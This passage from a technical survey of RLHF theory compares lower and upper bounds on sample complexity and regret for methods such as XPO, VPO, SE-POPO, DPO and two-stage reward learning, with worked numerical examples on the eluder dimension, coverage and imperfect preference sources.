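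Because of the minimum, the number of rounds is exponential in the reward range only if the reference policy is exponentially unlikely to give a good response. If it gives each good response once in 100 samples, the theorem covers 100 rounds, however large $r_{\max}$ is. Even at its largest, the lower bound is far below XPO's upper bound. For a reward range of 10, the lower bound is 11,000 rounds, while the upper bound contains a factor of $2.4 \times 10^{17}$. Much of XPO's exponent may therefore be an artifact of the proof.

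Both results are lower bounds for specific algorithms. The second, Li and Yan's example, covers only a sampler that stays fixed at the reference policy. It doesn't cover SE-POPO, which replaces its sampler after every stage. Nor does it cover the versions of XPO with other samplers for which Xie and colleagues also prove guarantees, including one that draws the second response from a mixture of all earlier policies.

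### Comparing each policy with the one before it

Li and Yan's own algorithm keeps the optimistic bonus but changes the calibration policy in every round. After round $t$, it fits the reward with a bonus for improvement over the current policy $\pi_t$, and takes the best regularized policy for that reward as $\pi_{t+1}$. In the next round, it compares a response from $\pi_t$ with one from $\pi_{t+1}$. This comparison tests the optimistic estimate of how much $\pi_{t+1}$ improves on $\pi_t$, and the policy used as the baseline gets better as training goes on.

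The guarantee is for bandits with $A$ responses and no prompts. It depends on how far the reference policy disagrees with people. Li and Yan assume that whenever one response is better than another by at least $\log\tau$, the reference policy gives the worse one at most $\kappa$ times as often. The regret in the regularized objective is then at most

$$\big(\tau + \kappa^{\beta}\, T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}\big) \times \text{a polynomial in } A,\; r_{\max} \text{ and } \log T$$

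Without a penalty, the regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$. The exponent of $T$ rises from 1/2 to only 0.505 with $\beta = 0.02$, and to 2/3 with $\beta = 1$. The number of rounds needed to reach an average shortfall of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^{2+\beta}$. A bad reference policy also has little effect when the penalty is weak. If $\kappa$ is a million, $\kappa^\beta$ is only 1.3 at $\beta = 0.02$, but a million at $\beta = 1$.

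A comparison with VPO is sound in this setting because both theorems bound regret in the same objective. On the three-response example, VPO has at least a 16% chance of losing 1/2 per round for exponentially many rounds, while the new algorithm's regret grows more slowly than $T$ and has no exponential factor. The new algorithm is therefore provably better in the worst case than VPO with the example's calibration policies when the ratio $r_{\max}/\beta$ is large enough. How large the ratio must be depends on a polynomial that Li and Yan do not write out.

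#### Two claims to be first

Chen and colleagues write that SE-POPO is the first online RLHF algorithm with a sample complexity polynomial in the reward scale. Li and Yan write that, to their knowledge, their algorithm is the first with regret polynomial in all model parameters, and they don't discuss SE-POPO in the main text. The claims are compatible if read narrowly. Chen and colleagues bound the data needed for a good final policy, whereas Li and Yan bound the loss over all rounds. The first bound is in terms of reward alone, with a penalty that vanishes as the data grow, and the second is in terms of the regularized objective, with a fixed penalty.

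Li and Yan's claim is harder to defend if it is read more broadly. Any guarantee for a final policy gives a regret bound if the learner trains for some of the rounds and uses the resulting policy for the rest. For SE-POPO, this gives a regret of order $T^{2/3}$ times a power of $R$, measured in reward without the penalty. Li and Yan get a better rate of $\sqrt{T}$ without a penalty, and they don't assume that preferences are linear. But their bound grows with the number of responses, so it can't be applied to a language model.

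### A fixed penalty and the rate in $T$

A fixed penalty makes the question harder because the learner has to estimate how bad the bad responses are. Suppose there are two responses, $\beta = 1$, and the reference policy gives the worse one $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as often as the better one. If the rewards differ by 10, the best regularized policy gives each response half the time. If they differ by 11, it gives the better one 73% of the time. No single policy comes within 0.029 of the best regularized objective value in both cases, so a learner must distinguish the two cases to reach that accuracy.

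The only useful comparison is between these two responses, and the worse one wins 45 times in a million in the first case and 17 times in a million in the second. By the two-point argument, every algorithm needs at least 96,000 comparisons to get within 0.029 in both cases with 95% probability. Increasing all the reward differences by 5, and adjusting the reference policy to match, multiplies this number by 148. The exponential dependence on the reward range is therefore unavoidable for this objective if the reference policy can be arbitrarily bad. Li and Yan's bound is consistent with this, since $\kappa$ and $\kappa^\beta$ are both $e^{10}$ here. Their bound is polynomial because it has the quality of the reference policy as a separate parameter.

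The earlier algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with exponential factors, while Li and Yan's has no such factors but a slower rate. They conjecture that removing the exponential requires a slower rate in $T$, with an exponent that depends on $\beta$. They argue that a stronger penalty puts more weight on staying close to the reference policy, while exploration mainly teaches the learner what people prefer. They give no lower bound for this, and leave open whether $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ is the best possible rate.

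Work from 2026 neither proves nor refutes the conjecture. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves regret that grows only logarithmically in $T$ for greedy sampling under the Bradley–Terry model. Its bound removes an earlier dependence on the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new responses can differ from what a learner predicts, but keeps a factor of order $\eta e^{2\eta}$, with $\eta = 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this factor is about 5 billion. If we ignore everything else in the two bounds, the logarithmic one becomes smaller than $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ only after about $5 \times 10^{21}$ rounds. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the exponential factor by optimising preference regret, as SE-POPO does. Proving the conjecture would require showing that every algorithm with polynomial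 factors has regret growing faster than $\sqrt{T}$ on some problem with a fixed penalty. A single algorithm with $\sqrt{T}$ regret and polynomial factors in the same setting would refute it.

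## A lower bound for one method against an upper bound for another

With unlimited data and flexible enough models, two-stage RLHF and DPO reach the same policy, but one may need fewer comparisons to get close to it. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, argue that DPO needs more. Their argument has the right form because it compares a lower bound on DPO's error with a smaller upper bound on a reward model's error.

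### Rewards that depend on few features

A reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ features is sparse if only $k$ of the weights are nonzero, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, give the example of a buyer who chooses a phone mainly by its price, camera and interface. The learner does not know in advance which features matter.

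Yao and colleagues measure error as the average squared error in the estimated reward difference over the pairs in the dataset. After $n$ comparisons, the best achievable worst-case error is of order $d/n$ if all $d$ weights may be nonzero, and $k\log(d/k)/n$ if at most $k$ of them are. They reach the second rate with an $\ell_0$-constrained estimator, which fits a reward to every set of $k$ features and keeps the best fit. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$ there are about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ sets, and finding the best one is computationally intractable in general. The $\ell_1$-regularized estimator instead pushes most weights to zero by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. It is practical to compute, but its general guarantee is only of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$.

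### Why DPO loses the sparsity

In the task that Shi and colleagues construct, a response consists of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. Its reward is

$$r(a,b) = \beta\, w_{\text{sparse}}\cdot\psi(a) + \beta\,\psi_1(a,b)$$

where $\psi$ gives $d$ features, $\psi_1$ is the first of them, and $w_{\text{sparse}}$ has $k$ nonzero weights. A reward model scores the finished response, so for the first token it only has to learn $w_{\text{sparse}}$.

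A language model chooses the first token before it has written the second, so the best policy has to take into account what is likely to follow. It gives the first token with probability

$$\pi^*(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\Big(w_{\text{sparse}}\cdot\psi(a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\, e^{\psi_1(a,b)}\Big)$$

Suppose a response can start with token A or token B, neither of which earns any reward itself, and let $\beta = 1$. After A, the reference policy chooses a token worth 2 or a token worth 0 with equal probability. After B, it always chooses a token worth 0. A reward model gives A and B the same score, but the best policy raises the odds of A over B by a factor of $(e^2+1)/2$, or about 4.2, relative to the reference policy.

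Shi and colleagues choose the features so that the logarithm in the formula equals $w_{\text{dense}}\cdot\psi(a)$ plus a constant, where every entry of $w_{\text{dense}}$ may be nonzero. DPO fits the policy directly, so it has to learn $w_{\text{sparse}} + w_{\text{dense}}$, which is not sparse. The resulting difference in sample complexity depends on generating the response token by token. If the policy has one linear score for the whole response, DPO and reward learning fit the same weights, and the difference disappears.

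### The bounds with numbers in them

For this task, Shi and colleagues prove upper bounds of order $k\log d/n$ and $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ for reward learning with the two sparse estimators, and a lower bound of order $d/n$ for DPO. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, and leaving out constants, these are:

| Comparisons | Reward learning, $\ell_0$ | Reward learning, $\ell_1$ | $d/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0009 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
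| 1 million | 0.00009 | 0.0096 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 0.00000009 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |

The $\ell_0$ bound is about 109 times smaller than $d/n$ in every row. The $\ell_1$ bound is smaller than $d/n$ only when $n$ is below $d^2/(k\log d)$, which is about 1.09 million comparisons.

However, the lower bound for DPO holds only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2\log d$, which is about 920 million here. At that sample size, the $\ell_1$ bound is about 30 times larger than $d/n$. For any $d$ and $k$, the $\ell_1$ bound is smaller than $d/n$ only when $n$ is too small for the DPO lower bound to hold, so the separation is proved only for the estimator that nobody can compute at this size. Yao and colleagues prove a faster rate of $k\log d/n$ for the $\ell_1$ estimator under an extra assumption about how the comparisons cover the features. That rate might give a separation for a practical method, but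 the theorem of Shi and colleagues uses the slower one.

The hundredfold advantage compares rates without their constants, and the theorems don't establish it for $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$. In the $\ell_0$ theorem of Yao and colleagues, the constant is about 1,300 when the weight vector has length at most 1 and no two feature vectors are more than 1 apart. With 95% confidence, the guarantee is then more than $90{,}000/n$, while DPO's lower bound would be $10{,}000/n$ if its constant were 1. Since $d$ grows much faster than $k\log d$, the separation does hold once $d$ is large enough. With a constant of 1 in DPO's bound, $d$ would have to exceed about 125,000.

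### What the separation depends on

Shi and colleagues state the lower bound for any estimator of DPO's parameters. Taken literally, that would contradict their upper bound. In their task, every reward model of the permitted form corresponds to a policy in DPO's class, so one could learn the sparse reward, convert it to a policy and use that policy's weights as the estimate, with an error of order $k\log d/n$.

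The two bounds are consistent because they assume the learner has different information. The lower-bound proof treats $w_{\text{dense}}$ as unknown, while the reward learner gets it through the features of the second token. The lower bound therefore covers only methods that don't use $w_{\text{dense}}$, such as standard DPO, where it cancels out of the loss. Adding a sparsity penalty to DPO's own weights would not help, because those weights are dense. The result is in effect a lower bound for DPO and closely related methods, which is enough for the comparison.

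The comparison depends just as much on the estimator used for the reward model. Developers usually fit reward models by maximum likelihood, without looking for sparsity. In this task, maximum likelihood for the reward model minimises the same function as DPO, with the weights shifted by $w_{\text{dense}}$. The two methods then estimate the same differences in reward, so two-stage RLHF as people normally run it has no advantage over DPO.

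The proof also needs several other conditions:

- The true reward and the best policy both lie in the classes that the learners search.
- Both learners already know the correct weights for the second token.
- In every recorded response the second token repeats the first.
- The comparisons test all $d$ feature directions about equally.
- Responses have two tokens. The theorems do not directly extend to three or more, though Shi and colleagues expect the same effect there.

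#### From rewards to policies

A smaller error in the reward matters only if it leads to a better policy. Shi and colleagues also bound the shortfall in the KL-regularized objective. It is at most of order $\sqrt{dk\log d/n}$ for two-stage RLHF with the $\ell_0$ estimator and at least of order $d^2/n$ for DPO, again for $n$ above $d^2\log d$. With a billion comparisons, these bounds are 0.03 and 0.1, so the advantage is threefold instead of a hundredfold. Beyond about 11 billion comparisons, the upper bound for RLHF exceeds the lower bound for DPO, so the bounds no longer show which method is better.

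Part of this loss looks avoidable, because the upper bound depends on the typical error in reward while the lower bound depends on the squared error. Zhao and colleagues bound the regularized shortfall by the squared error. Their inequality would give RLHF a bound of order $dk\log d/n$ here and restore the factor of a hundred.

The lower bound for DPO's policy has a more serious weakness. An ordinary lower-bound proof fixes the hard problem before the learner sees any data. This proof sets the vocabulary and the reference policy after the learner has seen the data, so that the features of most tokens point in the same direction as the learner's error or in the opposite direction. There may therefore be no single task on which DPO does that badly on average over datasets. The result about reward error does not have this problem and is the stronger of the two.

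### When the models cannot represent the answer

Everything so far assumes realizability, meaning that the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the best policy. Real models may fail on either count. InstructGPT, for instance, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. Shi and colleagues work out what each method achieves with unlimited data when one or both classes are too small:

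| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the best policy | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is never worse, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes correspond exactly; otherwise either can win |

In the second row, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO finds the policy that best predicts the recorded choices, which may not be the best one available. Collecting new comparisons online does not always close this gap. In the third row, RLHF optimizes against an inadequate reward model, while DPO does not use a reward model. Shi and colleagues think a policy is more likely to be inadequate than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to account for later tokens.

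Online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO when the reward class and the policy class are both inadequate. In one example, three responses have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, the reference policy gives each equally often, and $\beta = 1$. The policy class forces the log-probability of the worst response to lie midway between those of the other two, so no policy can rank all three correctly. Offline DPO and RLHF with a matching reward class both give the best response about 59% of the time, for an average reward of 15.8. Online DPO gives it about 87% of the time, for an average of 21.0. As its policy improves, more of its comparisons include the best response, and it fits those at the expense of the others. But online DPO also gets new labels during training, so the example partly compares two ways of collecting data.

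### Experiments with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. In the experiments on inadequate models, they used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. They compared RLHF with online DPO, using 10,000 prompts for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

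RLHF did better when only the policy was restricted, and DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted. DPO also did better when both were restricted, which is consistent with the theory but not implied by it. With neither restricted, RLHF's advantage grew as the reward scale increased from 0.4 to 4. In the runs with an unrestricted reward model, RLHF used the true reward, so these runs do not measure how many labels it takes to learn a reward model.

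A separate experiment did vary the amount of data, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which labellers judge both which response is better and which is safer. The team trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same language model, then compared the reward model with the reward implied by DPO's probabilities. Both reached at least 85% accuracy on the training data. With fewer comparisons, the explicit reward model did better on both kinds of label.

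This is evidence that reward models learn more from small datasets, but not that sparsity is the reason. The paper describes no sparsity penalty in this training, and without one the theory predicts a tie in the two-token task. The sample sizes are also far from those in the theorem. The last layer of GPT-2 Large has 1,280 features, so $d^2\log d$ is about 12 million.

Larger studies by other groups have had mixed results. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Ivison and colleagues in which RLHF beat DPO when it had a good reward model. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper to a weak reward model. Both explanations fit the table, but they were made after the fact, since neither study was designed to vary which class was inadequate.

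### An earlier comparison for log-linear policies

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already compared the two methods on fixed datasets. They assume that rewards are linear in $d_R$ features and lie between 0 and 1, and that the logarithms of the policy's probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. They measure the loss in reward alone. Leaving out coverage and logarithms, their results are

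$$\text{RLHF: } \Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\right) + D, \qquad \text{DPO: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\right) + D$$

where $D$ is the loss that comes from the KL penalty, which does not vanish as the data grow unless $\beta$ shrinks too.

The lower bounds behind these two expressions are of different kinds. For RLHF, Nika and colleagues use Zhu and colleagues' lower bound for the problem itself, which also applies to DPO. For DPO, they construct a particular set of features and derive a lower bound on DPO's loss for those features.

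The paper then sets $D$ aside and suggests that DPO does better when $n$ is much larger than the number of features, and RLHF when $n$ is smaller. With 100 features for each method, $\beta = 0.1$ and a million comparisons, the terms other than $D$ are 0.01 for RLHF and 0.001 for DPO. But the 0.01 is a lower bound on the total loss of any algorithm, so DPO's total loss is also at least 0.01 in the worst case. The rest of DPO's loss is in $D$, which can easily be the largest part. Suppose the best response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference policy produces the best response once in 1,000 samples. Then the best regularized policy has a loss of 0.043 even with unlimited data.

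If the reward and the policy use the same features, the two methods fit the same weights, as Shi and colleagues observe. The gap between 0.01 and 0.001 then comes from how the bounds split the loss, not from a difference between the methods. The claim about small $n$ fails because the expression for RLHF exceeds 1, which is more than any policy can lose, when $n$ is below the number of features. The DPO theorem also requires a large $n$.

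Nika and colleagues also consider choosing $\beta$ to suit the sample size, which makes DPO's bound $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. They conclude that RLHF outperforms DPO when the reward is much simpler than the policy, as they expect in tasks with many steps. This conclusion requires DPO's loss to actually grow with $d_P$. Their lower bound also contains a coefficient, $\kappa$, that measures how strongly a change in the policy's weights affects the objective. They treat $\kappa$ as a constant, but Shi and colleagues point out that it may depend on the number of features. It is at most $1/d_P$, because the feature vectors have length at most 1, and this cancels the $d_P$ in the bound. A tighter proof may recover the factor, as Shi and colleagues do for their own construction.

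The bounds support the conclusion that RLHF with a small penalty is close to optimal in $n$ and $d_R$ when the comparisons cover all the features well. This does not imply that DPO is worse (see the earlier table of valid inferences), since DPO may also be close to optimal.

For a true reward that is not linear, Nika and colleagues give only upper bounds. If the best linear reward is off by up to $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, the bound for RLHF has an extra $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ that more data does not reduce, while DPO's extra term shrinks with $\beta$. They infer that RLHF cannot avoid this error, but an upper bound cannot establish that. Shi and colleagues later filled this gap with a problem on which RLHF with an inadequate reward class does strictly worse than DPO, even with unlimited data.

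## Why many RLHF methods have no lower bound

The RLHF survey by Kaufmann and colleagues contains two tables of theoretical guarantees, with eight entries for online learning and four for offline learning. The entries come from ten papers, and every guarantee listed is an upper bound.

The tables make lower bounds look rarer than they are. In the text of the survey, Kaufmann and colleagues credit three of the ten papers with lower bounds or minimax rates: *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and Zhu and colleagues' paper on pessimism. They mention none for the other seven, though the survey may have left some out. The tables also omit DPO and every method with a KL penalty. Most of the lower bounds in the earlier sections are newer than the papers in the tables.

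Authors' descriptions of their own bounds can also mislead. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) calls its regret guarantees "tight", but the guarantees in its list of contributions are upper bounds. They are of order $SHd\sqrt{T}$ if the learner knows the environment's transitions, and $(\sqrt{d}+H^2+S)\sqrt{dT}+\sqrt{SATH}$ if it doesn't. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and 100 features, these are $20{,}000\sqrt{T}$ and about $1{,}330\sqrt{T}$. A learner that knows the transitions can ignore them and run the algorithm for unknown transitions, so this knowledge can't make the problem 15 times harder. Unless the omitted factors differ greatly, the bound for known transitions is loose.

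### Hard problems that fit the setting

A lower-bound proof must use hard problems from the class the theorem covers. For RLHF, this usually means the winning probabilities must come from a reward. Suppose a proof uses three responses, where the first beats the second 60% of the time, the second beats the third 60% of the time, and the third beats the first 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two probabilities imply that the first response beats the third 69% of the time, so this problem can't support a lower bound for Bradley–Terry preferences.

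The hard problems used to prove a lower bound must also suit the objective. A KL penalty makes small mistakes much less harmful, so the classical hard problems give the wrong rate for regularized RLHF. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) proves a lower bound for a fixed penalty coefficient and omits the dependence on that coefficient from the stated rate. The bound applies to learners with differential privacy, which limits how much any one data point can affect the result. One term, $d/n$ for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, comes from Zhao and colleagues. The proof of the privacy term uses two problems that differ only at one informative prompt, where the best response changes.

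The paper's upper bound does include the penalty coefficient. The two bounds match, up to logarithmic factors and in a stated regime, in their dependence on the number of comparisons, the number of features and the privacy parameter. It is still unknown how much more data a private learner needs when the penalty is weaker.

### Following an algorithm's own data

An algorithm-specific lower bound is easiest to prove when the data are fixed. In the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues, one comparison is between responses 2 and 3, and all the others are between responses 1 and 2. Response 3's reward is 1 higher than response 2's, so response 2 wins their comparison about 27% of the time. When it does, the maximum-likelihood learner has at least an even chance of choosing response 1 or 2 instead of the best one, response 4, and so losing at least 1. The average loss is therefore at least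 $0.26 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.13$. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 don't help, because the error is in the estimate of response 3's reward.

An online algorithm might compare responses 2 and 3 again and correct the error. To prove that it fails, a theorist has to work out which comparisons it will collect after each mistake and show that it keeps leaving out the ones it needs. Li and Yan could do this for VPO because the optimistic fit has a simple form in their three-response example. When the policy is a neural network trained by gradient steps, the next policy has no simple description.

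### The eluder dimension

If a reward class is more complicated than a weighted sum of features, theorists need another measure of how hard it is to learn. Many proofs for online learning use the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013.

Fix a scale $\alpha$. A response $x$ is independent of earlier responses $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if the class contains two reward functions $f$ and $g$ with

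$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}\;\le\;\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad |f(x)-g(x)|>\alpha$$

In other words, the two functions nearly agree on everything the learner has seen but disagree about $x$. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each response is independent of those before it, at a single scale of at least $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues describe it as the number of mistakes a learner must make in the worst case to identify the unknown function. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) proves that it is at most the number of possible inputs, and that for linear functions it is the number of features, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 responses with unrelated rewards, it is 1,000, because knowing 999 of the rewards does not help predict the last.

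The eluder dimension gives upper bounds because it limits how often an optimistic learner can be badly wrong about a response it tries. In the regret bound of Chen, Zhong and colleagues, the term from learning preferences is of order $\sqrt{d_E\, T \log N}$, where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension of the class of preference functions and $N$ is its covering number. They prove a nearly matching lower bound only for the linear case.

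A lower bound of this form can't hold for every class, because some classes with a large eluder dimension are easy to learn. Suppose one of 1,024 responses is the best and the other 1,023 are equally bad. Ten other responses serve as clues. Each has a reward 1 above or 1 below that of a known response, and together they encode the number of the best response in binary. By Hoeffding's inequality, comparing each clue with the known response 50 times, or 500 comparisons in all, identifies the best response with at least 95% probability. But the eluder dimension is at least 1,023, because a learner that tries the 1,024 responses in order can't predict the reward of any of them until it reaches the best one. An optimistic learner may do this, because it chooses responses that could be the best, and none of the clues could be. The eluder dimension is therefore a better guide to how many comparisons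 optimistic algorithms need than to how many the problem requires.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues bound the eluder dimension of models with a curve like Bradley–Terry's by a quantity proportional to $r^2$, where $r$ is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest. For the Bradley–Terry curve, $r^2$ is about 30 million if rewards differ by up to 10. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves that some condition on the shallowest slope is necessary to bound the eluder dimension of such models.

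Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that a version of the eluder dimension can grow exponentially for logistic models. With enough features, their lower bound contains the factor $e^{S/4300}$, where $S$ limits the length of the weight vector (roughly, the size of the rewards). At $S = 10$ this factor is 1.002, so it matters only when $S$ is in the thousands. Because the bound is on the eluder dimension and not on the data that any learner needs, it limits only what proofs based on that measure can achieve.

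Bakhtiari and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only functions close to the true one. Their learner sees the outcome of one action at a time, such as whether a user clicked on an advertisement, rather than a comparison between actions. The main term of their regret bound has no exponential factor, and a factor of $e^S$ remains only in terms that grow at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. An exponentially large eluder dimension therefore doesn't imply exponentially large regret in the long run.

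### New kinds of feedback

When researchers study a new kind of feedback, the upper bound often contains a quantity that no earlier lower bound accounts for. In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, the data only needs to cover each step of the best policy well. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead measures coverage over whole trajectories, because that is what people compare.

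These two kinds of coverage can differ exponentially. Suppose there are ten steps, each with a single state and two actions, and the data-collecting policy chooses at random. Each of the best policy's actions appears in half the data, but its whole trajectory appears on average only once in 1,024 samples. The paper's lower bounds show that good coverage of individual steps does not guarantee efficient learning from trajectory comparisons, even when each step has its own reward. A lower bound copied from ordinary reinforcement learning would not have included this dependence on trajectory coverage. More assumptions, for example about the structure of the reward, might remove it.

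Later work can reuse such a result. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites it to explain why trajectory coverage appears in its own upper bound. The paper also describes its labelled-data requirement as matching the earlier algorithm's. Both requirements are upper bounds, so the match does not show that either algorithm is optimal.

When preferences cover several objectives, the bounds depend on parameters that don't appear in bounds for a single reward. *The Minimax Complexity of Preference-Based Decision Making in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives lower bounds that depend on the dimension, curvature and separation of the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that can't improve on one objective without losing on another. It also reports an algorithm with matching upper bounds under mild assumptions about smoothness and noise.

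### Borrowed lower bounds

Authors sometimes rely on a lower bound from a related problem instead of proving their own. This can be sound when the related problem is no harder. For example, a learner that sees rewards can use them to simulate Bradley–Terry labels, so any task that is impossible with rewards is also impossible with comparisons. Chen, Zhong and colleagues use a similar argument for their linear lower bound. They convert problems in which the learner gets one yes-or-no judgement per episode into problems with comparisons, so a fast algorithm for comparisons would also solve the original problems quickly. However, a borrowed bound may be much too low, because it leaves out any difficulty that arises only with comparisons.

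The case for borrowing a lower bound from another setting is weaker for policy-gradient methods. According to Paczolay and colleagues, researchers commonly believed that the $\epsilon^{-3}$ rate was optimal because of a lower bound for nonconvex stochastic optimization. In that setting the samples come from a fixed distribution, whereas in reinforcement learning the distribution changes with the policy.

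Instead of the analogy, Paczolay and colleagues give lower bounds in a black-box feedback model, which hides the states and actions. The learner receives only the rewards and the log-probability gradients of the hidden actions, so it can't compute the importance weights that their own algorithm uses. In the hard problems, one state's reward is computed directly from the policy's parameters, which can't happen in an ordinary environment. The number of parameters in these problems may grow as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so the rates might not apply to a policy of fixed size.

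These theorems also concern numerical rewards, not comparisons. They leave open whether the same rates are necessary when the learner sees states and actions and the rewards do not depend on the policy's parameters.

Publishing incentives may also discourage lower bounds, though this is conjecture. An upper bound is enough to present a new algorithm, and a lower bound takes a separate proof.

### Several imperfect sources of preferences

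*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a lower bound can add. In each of $K$ episodes, $M$ sources, such as annotators or reward models, compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from an ideal labeller's by at most $\omega$ in total over all episodes. Regret is the loss in the probability, under the ideal labeller, of beating the reference policy.

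When the learner knows the environment's transitions, the algorithm's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. In the worst case, any algorithm's regret is at least of order the larger of $\sqrt{K/M}$ and $\omega$, up to the same factors. The $\sqrt{K/M}$ term comes from random noise in the labels, which averages out with more sources.

Adding more sources can't remove the dependence on $\omega$. Suppose there are 10,000 episodes, $\omega = 100$, and one of two actions beats the reference policy 51% of the time while the other beats it 50% of the time. If every source chooses at random, each deviates from the ideal by at most 0.01 per episode, so its total stays within 100. The labels then contain no information about which action is better, so however many sources the learner has, it chooses wrongly half the time on average and loses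 about $5{,}000 \times 0.01 = 50$.

Shi, Liang and colleagues also give an algorithm-specific lower bound for a standard optimistic learner that pools all labels and treats them as unbiased. On some problem its regret is at least of order $\min(\omega\sqrt{K}, K)$. With 10,000 episodes, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of features, the bounds are:

| Total deviation $\omega$ | Sources $M$ | Unavoidable for any learner | Guarantee of the new algorithm | Unavoidable when ignoring imperfection |
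|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 51 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 50 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 100 | 150 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 | 10,000 |

The new algorithm's guarantee is below the last column in every row, but the advantage shrinks as the number of features grows. With ten features, the guarantee for $\omega = 10$ and four sources rises from 60 to 600, against 1,000 for the learner that ignores imperfection. The counterexample uses a preference curve that is exactly linear in the middle, so it does not directly cover the Bradley–Terry model. For the counterexample's decisive step, Shi, Liang and colleagues cite earlier work on corrupted linear bandits instead of constructing the corruption themselves.

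The lower bound also helps in deciding how many sources to use. The two terms are equal when $M = K/\omega^2$, and beyond that point extra sources bring little benefit. With 10,000 episodes, that point is about 100 sources if $\omega = 10$, but only one if $\omega = 100$. An upper bound alone could not rule out a better algorithm that benefits more from the extra sources.

The upper and lower bounds match less closely when the learner doesn't know the transitions, because the upper bound then has another term, $\sqrt{H^2 d_P^3 K}$, that the lower bound lacks. Here $d_P$ is the number of features that describe the transitions. With a million episodes, ten steps, ten features of each kind and four sources, this term is about 316,000, while the term for label noise is 5,000. Increasing the number of sources to 400 reduces the label-noise term to 500 but doesn't change the other, because extra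 labels provide no new observations of the environment. Shi, Liang and colleagues write out the proof of the lower bound only for one-step episodes and cite standard constructions for longer ones.

### Whether a missing lower bound is a defect

A missing lower bound should not count against a method. A problem lower bound applies to every algorithm, so proving one doesn't change how well any particular algorithm works. An algorithm-specific lower bound does count against the method it concerns, but finding one requires someone to study that method. VPO has one because Li and Yan examined it closely, while a worse method could have none because nobody has examined it.

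It is fair to criticize the lack of a lower bound when authors claim that their guarantee is tight or that a rival method needs more data, since both claims require one. Without a lower bound, researchers also don't know whether to look for a better algorithm or a better proof.

AI may make such proofs easier. In OpenAI's matrix-multiplication result of November 2026, AI proved a difficult lower bound. That bound concerns computing steps, so it is only indirect evidence about how hard sample-complexity proofs for RLHF will be. Theorists still have to choose a class of problems and a feedback model that resemble RLHF. Software such as Lean can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions describe how people train language models.

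## Model-free RLHF and the claim that it is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) prove an upper bound for an algorithm called BSAD in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. From this bound for one algorithm, they conclude that learning from comparisons in general is almost no harder than learning from rewards, and that reward models may be unnecessary. They also call BSAD model-free, a term with several meanings in RLHF.

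### Three meanings of "model-free"

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model-free method does not estimate how the environment moves from state to state. The standard example is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state and updates it from experience. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and Allen-Zhu, 2018) describes such methods as simpler and more flexible than model-based ones, but notes that experiments had suggested they need more data.

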